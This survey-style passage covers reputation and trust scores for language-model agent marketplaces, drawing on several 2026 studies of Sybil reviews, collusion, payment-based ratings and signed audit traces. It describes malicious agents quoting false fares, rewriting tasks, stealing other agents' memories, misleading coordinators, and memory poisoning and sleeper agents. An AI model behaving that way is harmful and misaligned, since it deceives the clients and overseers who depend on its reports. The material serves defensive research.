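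Kim and colleagues compared different models, not copies of one. The closest they came to testing copies was a pair of closely related Llama models, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing peers from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent answers.

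Suppose two peers are each right 70% of the time and give the same fare. The value of their agreement depends on how their errors are related:

| Relationship between the errors | Chance that the agreed fare is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong | 94% |
| Independent, with the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 90% |
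| Identical | 70% |

In the last row, the second peer adds nothing. Real peers may also tend to be wrong on the same questions, a tendency that Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes it: the percentage of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all pairs in which at least one model is wrong. It would be 11% for the peers in the middle row and 100% for those in the last row.

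Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

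Shared errors can distort trust scores. If a score rewards agreement with the majority, as DySCo's does, three peers that run the same model and make the same mistake can lower the score of a fourth peer that is right. A model that judges other agents' work can also accept errors that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

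Shared errors can also look like collusion. Two peers that both quote $412 for a $389 flight may be colluding, or they may run the same model. A client can't see which model a peer uses, but it can compare the peers' errors on fares it has checked. If two peers are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same look-up only about once in 2,500 look-ups. Even one joint error in the first 100 would suggest a common cause, because independent peers would have one only about 4% of the time.

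## How are the scores themselves manipulated, and what do live networks show?

Peers that run the same model can accidentally distort one another's scores, and an attacker can distort scores deliberately by fabricating the evidence behind them.

### Five attacks and their countermeasures

| Attack | What the attacker does | What makes it possible | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | Creates many accounts that act as customers or reviewers | New accounts are cheap, and each one counts | Limit the influence of each owner, or make each account expensive |
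| Collusive praise | Agrees with other agents to exchange good reports | Nobody can check the reports | Give more weight to trusted reporters, and look for closed groups |
| False complaints | Reports failures that never happened | A false complaint lowers a score as much as a true one | Require proof of a transaction, and limit each reporter's weight |
| New identity | Drops a name with a bad record and returns under another | A newcomer scores better than a known cheat | Start newcomers low and raise them slowly |
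| Alternating conduct | Cheats, behaves well until its score recovers, then cheats again | Good conduct makes up for bad | Make trust slower to regain than to lose, and give more weight to costly failures |

False complaints are especially effective against agents with high ratings. Suppose one fare agent has ten ratings that average 70 on a 100-point scale. Its owner would need 50 fake ratings of 100 to raise the average to 95. If a second agent has ten ratings that average 95, a rival needs only four fake zeros to bring that average below 70.

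A peer can manipulate its score without fake accounts by alternating between right and false answers. Under the Beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9, where each failure counts three times as much as a success, a peer that repeats four right answers and one false one settles into a cycle in which its score never falls below 0.5. A client with a threshold of 0.5 would accept one false fare in every five look-ups indefinitely.

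Raising the threshold to 0.7 would force the peer to give 15 right answers between false ones. But it would also shut out an honest peer that is right 90% of the time as soon as it made a mistake.

### Who pays for cheap identities?

Suppose the cheating peer makes $400 from each false group fare, and a new identity costs it one cent. If newcomers could sell group fares immediately, the peer would cheat once, drop the name and return under another. No scoring rule could stop this, because the bad record would always belong to a name the peer no longer used.

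The client can prevent this only by making a fresh start cost more than $400. It could demand a deposit and keep it after a fraud, or it could restrict newcomers to small jobs until they had given up at least that much income. A newcomer's score must also be no higher than the score of a peer with a bad record. Under the basic Beta rule newcomers start at 0.5, so any peer with a lower score can raise it by changing its name.

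Honest newcomers bear much of this burden because the client can't tell them from returning cheats. The method works because a cheat bears it again after every fraud, while an honest newcomer bears it only once. A refundable deposit burdens honest agents less than a long probation, but it favours those with money to spare. Clients also lose out when a newcomer is better than the peers they already use, and established peers gain because they face less competition.

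A common compromise is to admit newcomers but give them little influence. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes this for a marketplace of agents. A new identity's influence grows over several reporting periods, unless the agent puts down a deposit or proves which software it runs. Each agent also gets a small starting share of the ranking so that clients can find it before it has a record, but this means an attacker gets a share for every identity it creates.

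### Can a competence score contain a clique?

Krishanamachari and Rajesh's ranking method, AgentRank-UC, combines usage (how often other agents call an agent) with competence (how well those calls turn out). Callers report totals for each peer and type of task, including calls, successes, quality, delay, cost and risk. The marketplace then calculates each agent's usage share:

x = α × (shares passed on by its callers) + (1 − α) × (its starting share)

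As in EigenTrust, each agent passes on its own share, here in proportion to the number of calls it makes to each peer. The constant α sets how much of the ranking comes from these calls. The competence share, y, works in the same way, except that better results give a call more weight. The final rank is proportional to

xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ

where p sets the importance of usage. If p is 0.5, an agent with shares of 0.04 for usage and 0.01 for competence ranks equal to one with 0.02 for both.

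Agents in a clique can raise their usage shares by calling one another repeatedly. To test this, Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated a market containing a clique of five to ten mediocre agents that mostly called each other. The simulation ran for 36 reporting periods and used no language models. These are the results at the end, averaged over three types of task:

| Ranking method | Clique's share of the ranking | Average competence of the top ten agents outside the clique |
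|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 16% | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 12% | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8% | 0.84 |
| Plain success rate | 7% | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC cut the clique's share by about a quarter compared with ranking by usage alone. Leaving usage out of the ranking reduced the share further, so in this test usage only helped the attackers.

The simulated clique was also unusually honest. Its members inflated their call counts but reported their successes and failures truthfully, whereas a real clique would report that every call succeeded. The simulation also made the members slightly slower and riskier than average, which lowered their competence scores. The test therefore gives little idea of how well the competence score would resist false reports.

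Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose that the marketplace audit 1% to 5% of the reported relationships in each period, for example by comparing the caller's count of calls with the peer's. Comparing counts could catch an agent that invented calls to a stranger, but not two colluding agents, which would report the same number. To catch them, the marketplace would need stronger evidence, such as proof from secure hardware.

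The paper also proves that a clique can't take over the whole ranking by increasing usage alone, provided its competence share stays below 100%. But under the paper's formula, with 100 agents, equal starting shares, α = 0.85 and p = 0.5, a clique of ten with 10% of the competence could still hold up to 89% of the ranking.

### What ERC-8004's records contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a live system, ERC-8004, the public registry of agents and feedback. The paper uses the registry's identity and feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from its launch on each blockchain in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May.

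By then, owners had registered 173,473 agents, but most existed only as entries in the registry. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. Many ratings also went to empty entries. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a description, so clients could not use the registry to contact them.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing where the reviewers' money came from. An account normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Their method was as follows:

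1. Find the account that first sent each reviewer this currency.
2. Trace that account's own first funder, and so on, and group reviewers whose money came from the same source.
3. Merge groups that share an address on different blockchains.

They left out funders that were smart contracts. They then removed the feedback from every flagged reviewer and recalculated the agents' scores:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
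|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged feedback on the score, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

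Across the three blockchains, about 82% of rated agents had no valid feedback left. The last row covers only agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, since the rest had no score to compare.

Flagged feedback raised scores only on Ethereum, where the last row covers just 164 agents. The median increase there was larger for agents that listed a service, at 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers choose the agents that clients are most likely to hire. Flagged feedback lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain and made little difference to the typical agent on Base. The feedback on these two chains doesn't look like ordinary paid praise, and some of it may come from automated services that rate agents in bulk, especially on Base, where many of the labels concern risk.

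### How reliable is the first-funder test?

A shared funder suggests, but doesn't prove, that one person controls the accounts. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange could have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues don't say whether they excluded exchange accounts, and they give no error rate for the test. The test can also miss fake accounts, because an attacker could fund each one from a different source or through a smart contract.

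The evidence is strongest for groups whose members also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder was linked to 20 reviewers that rated 312 agents. They wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of these ratings gave a score of 70, and the group posted 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. So most of the feedback there came from one apparently automated group, even if the test wrongly flagged some other groups.

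On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then made no further transactions. The main test, which looks for shared funders, can miss a group like this. Xiong and colleagues found it separately by tracing the contract's funds back to the operator. Its 800 ratings are less than 1% of the feedback on Base, so the 90.6% figure for that blockchain comes mainly from the shared-funder test.

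Payment records provide a check that doesn't depend on who funded whom. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for services over the web. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a payment to anyone, though some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way.

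On Base, feedback that claimed proof of payment was as likely to come from flagged reviewers as feedback with no evidence. The share was 92.6% for both. ERC-8004 doesn't check the claims, so a reviewer can cite a payment that never happened or that somebody else made.

But 669 of the 770 claims on Base referred to real payments, and nearly all of those payments went through one escrow service. At least 612 of the 669 claims came from flagged reviewers. Either the people behind coordinated accounts make real payments, or the test has flagged genuine customers of one platform.

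### A fake rating for a quarter of a cent

ERC-8004's contract can calculate an average for any set of reviewers that a client selects. It accepts positive or negative values with up to 38 zeros. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target τ. The value needed is

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

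A client can block this attack by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several perfect ratings to raise a score:

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings that average 60 would need 30 more perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents would need far fewer because they have so few ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one perfect rating would bring the median agent to 90, and that five or fewer would be enough for 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain.

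The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one fake rating but still a very small amount of money. Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score.

Using the median rating instead of the average would prevent one extreme value from deciding the score. But rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings on average, so an attacker could outnumber the genuine reviewers for a few cents.

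Even honest ratings are hard to combine, because reviewers use different scales. Some feedback labelled "review" runs from 0 to 5 and some from 0 to 100, and 730 values on the Base blockchain are revenue figures. An agent's score on one blockchain also poorly predicts its score on another. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05.

### Ratings from payments

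Payments are harder to fake than reviews if the money has to go to someone the attacker doesn't control. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use payments to rate agents without asking for feedback. They did the work at Circle Research, part of a company that has a commercial interest in this market because it issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments.

One dataset contains 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days from March to August 2026. The median payment was one cent. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers.

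Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings, based on what other customers of its existing providers have bought. Suppose the travel agent has paid a hotel agent $6. Company X has paid $10 to the same hotel agent and $10 to a fare agent that the travel agent has never used. Company Y has paid $2 to each. Anduin treats the payments as pipes whose width is the amount paid, and measures how much could flow from the travel agent to the fare agent through the hotel agent and the two companies. It has three versions:

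- The flow version makes both companies share the travel agent's $6, so the fare agent's rating is 6.
- The sum version lets each company use the full $6. Company X can carry 6 and Company Y can carry 2, so the rating is 8.
- The amplified version doubles the $6 because two companies use both agents, and lets them share the total. Company X can then carry 10 and Company Y 2, so the rating is 12.

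Fake customers can pay the attacker's own fare agent at almost no cost, because the money stays with the attacker. But to affect the travel agent's ratings, they must also pay a provider that the travel agent already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed the total the attacker pays to such providers, however many accounts it creates.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. The second assumption would fail for the cheating fare peer, which gives correct fares for single tickets and so would have many honest customers. Each of them could raise its rating for free. The hotel agent also still provides the service the attacker paid for, so the attacker's real cost is lower if it can use or resell that service.

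### What it costs to mislead Anduin

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings by using 90 days of past payments to rank possible new providers for 813 buyers, then checking whether the provider each buyer chose next was at the top of its list. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to reach the top of all 813 lists, or to get into the top 25. All the methods below except Anduin are simple comparisons. "Fellow customers" are buyers that share a provider with the buyer receiving the ratings.

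| Ranking method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount that fellow customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

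The lists had 381 candidates on average, so 22.8% is far better than chance. The amplified version predicted the next provider about as well as counting fellow customers, but an attacker would have to spend 23 times as much to reach first place, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Ramji and colleagues simulated this cost and didn't observe anyone attacking Anduin.

The best target is cheaper than the 20% figure suggests. The largest buyer spent $12,612 in the 90 days, but an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. An attacker that delivered nothing would break even if the buyer then moved just 2.3% of its spending to it. Buyers that consider several providers are also easier to reach, since a top-25 place on all 813 lists costs $554, or about 68 cents per buyer.

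The test also measures only whether Anduin can predict what a buyer will choose, not whether the provider does good work. A customer who pays for a false fare adds to the peer's rating just like one who gets the right fare. Just over half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once, and others may have been disappointed.

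Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction. Ramji and colleagues got their best predictions (25.5% ranked first) by counting the days on which a buyer had paid a provider. An attacker would need time as well as money to fake this, but the researchers left time out of their main cost estimates because they couldn't put a price on it. Regular customers may still miss errors they can't check.

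Newcomers are again at a disadvantage. A buyer gets no rating for a provider until one of the buyer's fellow customers has paid that provider, and a buyer that has never paid anybody gets no ratings at all. The test covered only providers that already had at least two customers, so it can't show how long a good new provider would wait for its first customer.

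## Which assumptions do the scores rest on, and what helps when they fail?

Better formulas and more expensive fake accounts only help if a peer's record is a good guide to its next job. That depends on four assumptions:

- The agent that earned the record is the one that will do the next job.
- The parties that report on it are honest.
- Peers fail independently of one another.
- Harm becomes visible soon enough for the client to respond.

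### Is it still the same agent?

When a fare peer's operator replaces the model behind it, the old score stays in place but describes an agent that no longer exists.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this makes reputation unsuitable for language-model agents altogether. They explain that among people, reputation helps strangers predict how a seller will behave and gives the seller a reason to behave well, because a bad rating loses them business.

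They list eight conditions for this to work. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember the consequences. Its conduct must be observable, penalties must hurt it, a new identity must be expensive, and others must learn from its punishment. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which persists, can suffer and is impossible to copy. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why agents don't:

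- An agent is a collection of parts. Its operator can change the model, prompt, tools or memory separately.
- Its character is adjustable. In one experiment they cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
- Its memory is detachable. The model's weights don't change during use, so a penalty has no lasting effect once the operator clears the record of it. Memory is also open to attack, and a method called MINJA planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending queries.
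- It is easy to copy. An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one in seconds.

The disciplining effect also has a threshold. Hu and colleagues cite a model by Nowak and Sigmund in which reputation can sustain cooperation only if

q > c/b

where q is the chance of knowing another party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the one helped. If helping costs $5 and is worth $20, q must exceed 0.25. A silent change to an agent has much the same effect as lowering q, because clients then know the reputation of something else.

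Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof that no useful score can resist fake identities if it treats all agents alike. The proof does not rule out scores based on one client's own dealings, such as Anduin's.

The argument is a stronger objection to using scores to discipline agents than to using them to predict behavior. A client that wants correct fares can rely on a score even if the peer feels no shame, as long as the peer's error rate stays fairly steady between changes and the score reacts when the rate shifts. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that agents drift and can deceive, but it doesn't show how much this reduces the accuracy of predicting a fare agent's next hundred answers from its record.

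One proposed remedy for silent changes is configuration binding, which ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the score. It is hard to decide what should count as a change. If memory updates count, a fare agent that stores each booking has its score reset after every job.

Even with weekly resets, a peer that handles 100 requests between prompt changes would never collect the 248 straight right answers that group bookings required under the basic Beta rule. Binding also doesn't protect against a sleeper agent, because its configuration stays the same when it attacks.

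### Scoring the operator

Instead of scoring the agent, a client could score the company that runs it. A company that loses customers when its agents fail has a reason to test a new model before installing it, and its staff will remember the loss even if the agent doesn't. Hu and colleagues accept that reputation works for companies, because the consequences ultimately fall on people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution.

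They expect this to work less well over time, though. Today's commercial services have identifiable operators, but as chains of delegation grow longer, a person may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. Some agents may have no responsible owner at all, for instance because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them. Hu and colleagues point to blockchain agents that already control their own wallets.

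This is a forecast, and they don't estimate how many agents lack a responsible owner. If a registered company runs the fare peer, scoring that company answers much of their objection.

An operator's score can hide differences between its agents, so it works best as a starting estimate for each new version. Suppose an operator's previous fare agent was right in 900 of 1,000 look-ups, and the new version's first five answers are wrong. If the client carries over the whole record, the score is still 0.89 after those five answers. If the client counts the old record as ten look-ups, the new version starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.59.

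### False reports in a chain of agents

Fake reviews on ERC-8004 show what happens when strangers' reports are unreliable. The same problem can arise within a single job when a peer does part of the work and passes the rest to another agent, because each later agent learns about the earlier steps from the agents before it.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tests what one malicious agent can do in such a chain. The experiments used AgentNet, in which each agent does what it can and then chooses which agent gets the remaining work. Teams of four agents worked on tasks from HiddenBench, a benchmark that gives each agent only some of the necessary facts. After training on 20 tasks, the teams attempted 20 new ones five times each, with a randomly chosen agent as the attacker.

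With GPT-6.1 Sol and no attacker, the teams solved 91 of the 100 runs. The table covers those 91. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| What the attacker does | Runs that reached the attacker | Failures among those runs | Failures among all 91 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Tells another agent to give a wrong answer | 73% | 86% | 63% |
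| Passes on a false intermediate result | 71% | 46% | 33% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| Alters the record of completed work | 74% | 43% | 32% |

Laws and colleagues report that one malicious agent can cause up to 100% task failure. That figure excludes runs in which no other agent passed work to the attacker. Even so, a single lying agent made the team fail about 70% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved.

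When the attacker tells an honest agent to return a wrong answer, a score based on results could easily penalize the honest agent instead of the attacker, because the honest agent delivers the answer to the user.

Laws and colleagues' defence replaces reports with a signed trace:

1. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it.
2. Each agent signs a message containing its result, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message.
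3. The next agent checks the chain and adds its own message.
4. After the task, an auditor repeats the checks. A language model then reads the steps and names the agent it considers malicious.

The hashes link the messages, so an attacker can't secretly change an honest agent's message or the history that agent signed. If an agent signs two different versions of the same step, the signed versions prove its misconduct. The checks added negligible delay compared with the models' running time.

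Some disputes still depend on one agent's word. If an agent says it rejected a message because of a bad signature, the auditor can't tell whether the sender signed it incorrectly or the receiver is lying, so it blames both. Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could settle such cases over time. Under their assumptions, two honest agents never have this dispute. A malicious agent that has this dispute once with each of nine honest peers would be blamed nine times, while each peer would be blamed once.

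### What the auditor has to see

Laws and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 attacks, including some that caused delays or stole information. The agents it flagged included the attacker 98% of the time on average. Its precision was only 83%, because the signature checks, which caught four of the attacks, flagged two agents each time. The auditor was weakest on false intermediate results, where it found the attacker 83% of the time. These false results are the most similar to the $412 fare, because someone reading the messages may have no true value to compare them with.

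The test favoured the auditor. Its prompt stated that exactly one agent was malicious and instructed it to name one even if none looked guilty. Every trace also contained an attack, so the test did not measure how often the auditor accuses an agent when there was no attack. Suppose users request audits of 100 bad results, of which only 20 came from attacks. The auditor would correctly name about 20 attackers, but it would also accuse an agent in each of the other 80 cases. If those accusations lowered trust scores, they would penalise many innocent agents.

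The share of attackers identified also depended heavily on the prompt. On seven of the attacks, it rose from 64% with a prompt about who had made a mistake, adapted from an earlier benchmark, to 96% with a prompt that described an attacker's possible goals. The increase was largest, from 14% to 100%, when the attacker extracted another agent's stored tasks.

The auditor needs each agent's public key and the text of every task, result and hand-over. It doesn't need access to the agents' models, system prompts or memories, so it can be used across companies, but it can't check whether a fare agent actually queried its database. The companies must also reveal the content of their work to the auditor and to later agents in the chain, which raises the same privacy problem as sharing the evidence behind a score. Users can run the auditor themselves, so it doesn't have to be a central authority.

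### When peers fail together

Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't collude. Collusion is also a problem for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for verifying and authorising agents across organisations. The paper describes an attack in which authorised agents act together in ways that look like ordinary cooperation between companies. This is hard to stop with fixed access rules because each agent has permission for its own actions.

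Peers can also fail together by accident, especially if they share a model. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which most agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A faulty update to one of these could affect many agents on the same day.

Individual scores can't show this risk, because a peer's own record looks the same whether it fails independently or together with others. Suppose the travel agent uses five peers, each with a 2% chance of failing on any given day. All five will fail on the same day about once in 300 million days if their failures are independent, but about once in 50 days if they share a fault and always fail together.

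A limit on total exposure works even when the agent doesn't know how its peers' failures are related. If the travel agent never has more than $5,000 at risk in unconfirmed bookings, it can't lose more than that before the results arrive, whether one peer fails or all five do. It has to delay or refuse some good bookings to stay within the limit.

### Harm that shows up too late

A score falls only after the client notices a problem. Suppose an airline's charges take a day to arrive, and the travel agent makes 20 group bookings a day through a peer that has started to cheat. At $500 a booking, the travel agent can lose $10,000 before the first bad result lowers the peer's score, and a harsher penalty wouldn't recover that money.

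Agents can also build trust quickly. Hu and colleagues warn of "speed washing", in which an agent completes many small jobs within hours and then exploits its record on one valuable job.

Some harm doesn't show up in the result. In one attack that Laws and colleagues tested, the malicious agent asked another agent for its stored past tasks. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it obtained 94% of the tasks that the other agent's memory had retrieved as relevant. When it asked every agent in turn, it obtained 93%. The team's accuracy was then 90%, compared with 91% without an attacker, so a client that scored its peers on correct answers would have had almost no sign of the theft.

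### Where a protocol deviation does damage

Instead of waiting for harm, a client can check a message before anyone acts on it. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied where such checks matter by following malicious information through whole tasks. In one example, a malicious service describes itself misleadingly so that a coordinator chooses it to answer whether a batch of payments has been approved. The coordinator then passes the reply to a payment operator. The deception does no damage if the operator checks the approval record, but it can if the operator relies on the reply and prepares the payments.

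Liu and colleagues built 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair differed only by one malicious change. The attacker was an ordinary participant with valid credentials and controlled only its own profile and messages. The tasks ran on A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which sends messages through a central coordinator.

They measured how often the change had its intended effect at the protocol step, then how often those successes affected the task's outcome. The ranges below cover three models, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra:

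| Protocol and type of deviation | Succeeded at the protocol step | Of those, affected the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, content given too much authority | 98–100% | 89–92% |
| A2A, wrong recipient or route | 97–100% | 73–75% |
| ANP, content given too much authority | 89–97% | 7–19% |
| ANP, outdated or misplaced information | 100% | 43–100% |
| ANP, wrong recipient or route | 57–67% | 93–100% |
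| BCS, wrong recipient or route | 48–67% | 100% |

On ANP, misleading content nearly always got through but rarely did harm, because later agents reinterpreted it or asked for evidence. Wrong routes were harder to create, but once created, the protocol sent work along them, and later checks rarely helped. A trust score that deducted the same amount for every violation would therefore deduct too much for misleading content on ANP and too little for wrong routes.

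Even when the client sees the harm, it may not know whose score to lower. Liu and colleagues gave a model the logs from harmful runs and asked it to identify the responsible agent. They graded its answers by F1, which falls with missed culprits and false accusations and is 100% when there are neither. With the protocols' own logs, F1 averaged 29.7% and was zero for ANP. Adding records of who was selected, what each agent received, who used it and what happened next raised the average to 95.5%.

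They also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. For example, the guard can let an agent read a reply as information but stop the reply from authorising a payment. It doesn't use a trust score. On 195 pairs of finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, it had these effects:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded at the protocol step | 86.1% | 53.8% |
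| Of those, attacks that affected the outcome | 65.5% | 31.2% |
| Pairs in which both tasks finished | 99.8% | 95.1% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that the guard cut the share of attacks that affected the outcome from about 56% to 17%. Its downside was uneven, with only 76.7% of pairs finishing for false claims about an agent's capabilities on BCS. "Finished" means only that the run produced a result to assess, so the last row can't show whether the guard made the completed work worse.

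The tasks simulated their business consequences. The same model ran the agents and judged the unclear outcomes, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles. Liu and colleagues also excluded collusion, so the results give little evidence of how the guard handles several peers that support one another's false claims.

### Six bases for trust

The guard works by limiting what a message can do, whatever the sender's record. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare this approach, which they call constraint, with five other bases for trust. The last column applies the four assumptions to each of them:

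| Basis | What it would mean for a fare peer | What the client still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A third party has certified the agent | The issuer is honest, and the agent hasn't changed since |
| Claim | The agent's own card lists fare look-ups | The agent describes itself truthfully |
| Proof | Cryptography shows that the agent followed a stated rule | The rule covers what matters |
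| Stake | The agent loses a deposit if it cheats | Someone detects the cheating and judges it honestly, in time |
| Reputation | Other clients have rated the agent | All four assumptions, if the client combines several peers |
| Constraint | The agent can't spend more than a set amount | The limit holds |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend proof and stake for actions with serious consequences, credentials for identifying and finding agents, and reputation as an additional signal. They compare these conceptually and don't test any combination.

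They also rate proof as a strong defence against hallucination, but an agent can still quote a wrong fare with a valid proof unless the proof covers whether the fare is correct.

A deposit deters cheating only if the client can detect it reliably. If the cheating peer gains $400 from each false group fare and the client catches one in four, the deposit must exceed $1,600 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the client catches only one in 20, the deposit must exceed $8,000, which could shut out small honest operators. The client must also be able to hold the deposit until the airline's charge arrives.

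In 2025, Hu and Rong still gave reputation a supporting role, but the following year they and Van Kleek rejected it for language-model agents. The earlier position fits the fare example better. The travel agent could complete a booking only if the airline's charge matches the quote. This would stop bookings on fares quoted too low, whoever quoted them, but it wouldn't catch the $412 quote, which may never lead to a booking. For quotes like that one, a record of how often spot checks have found the peer's quotes too high would still help.
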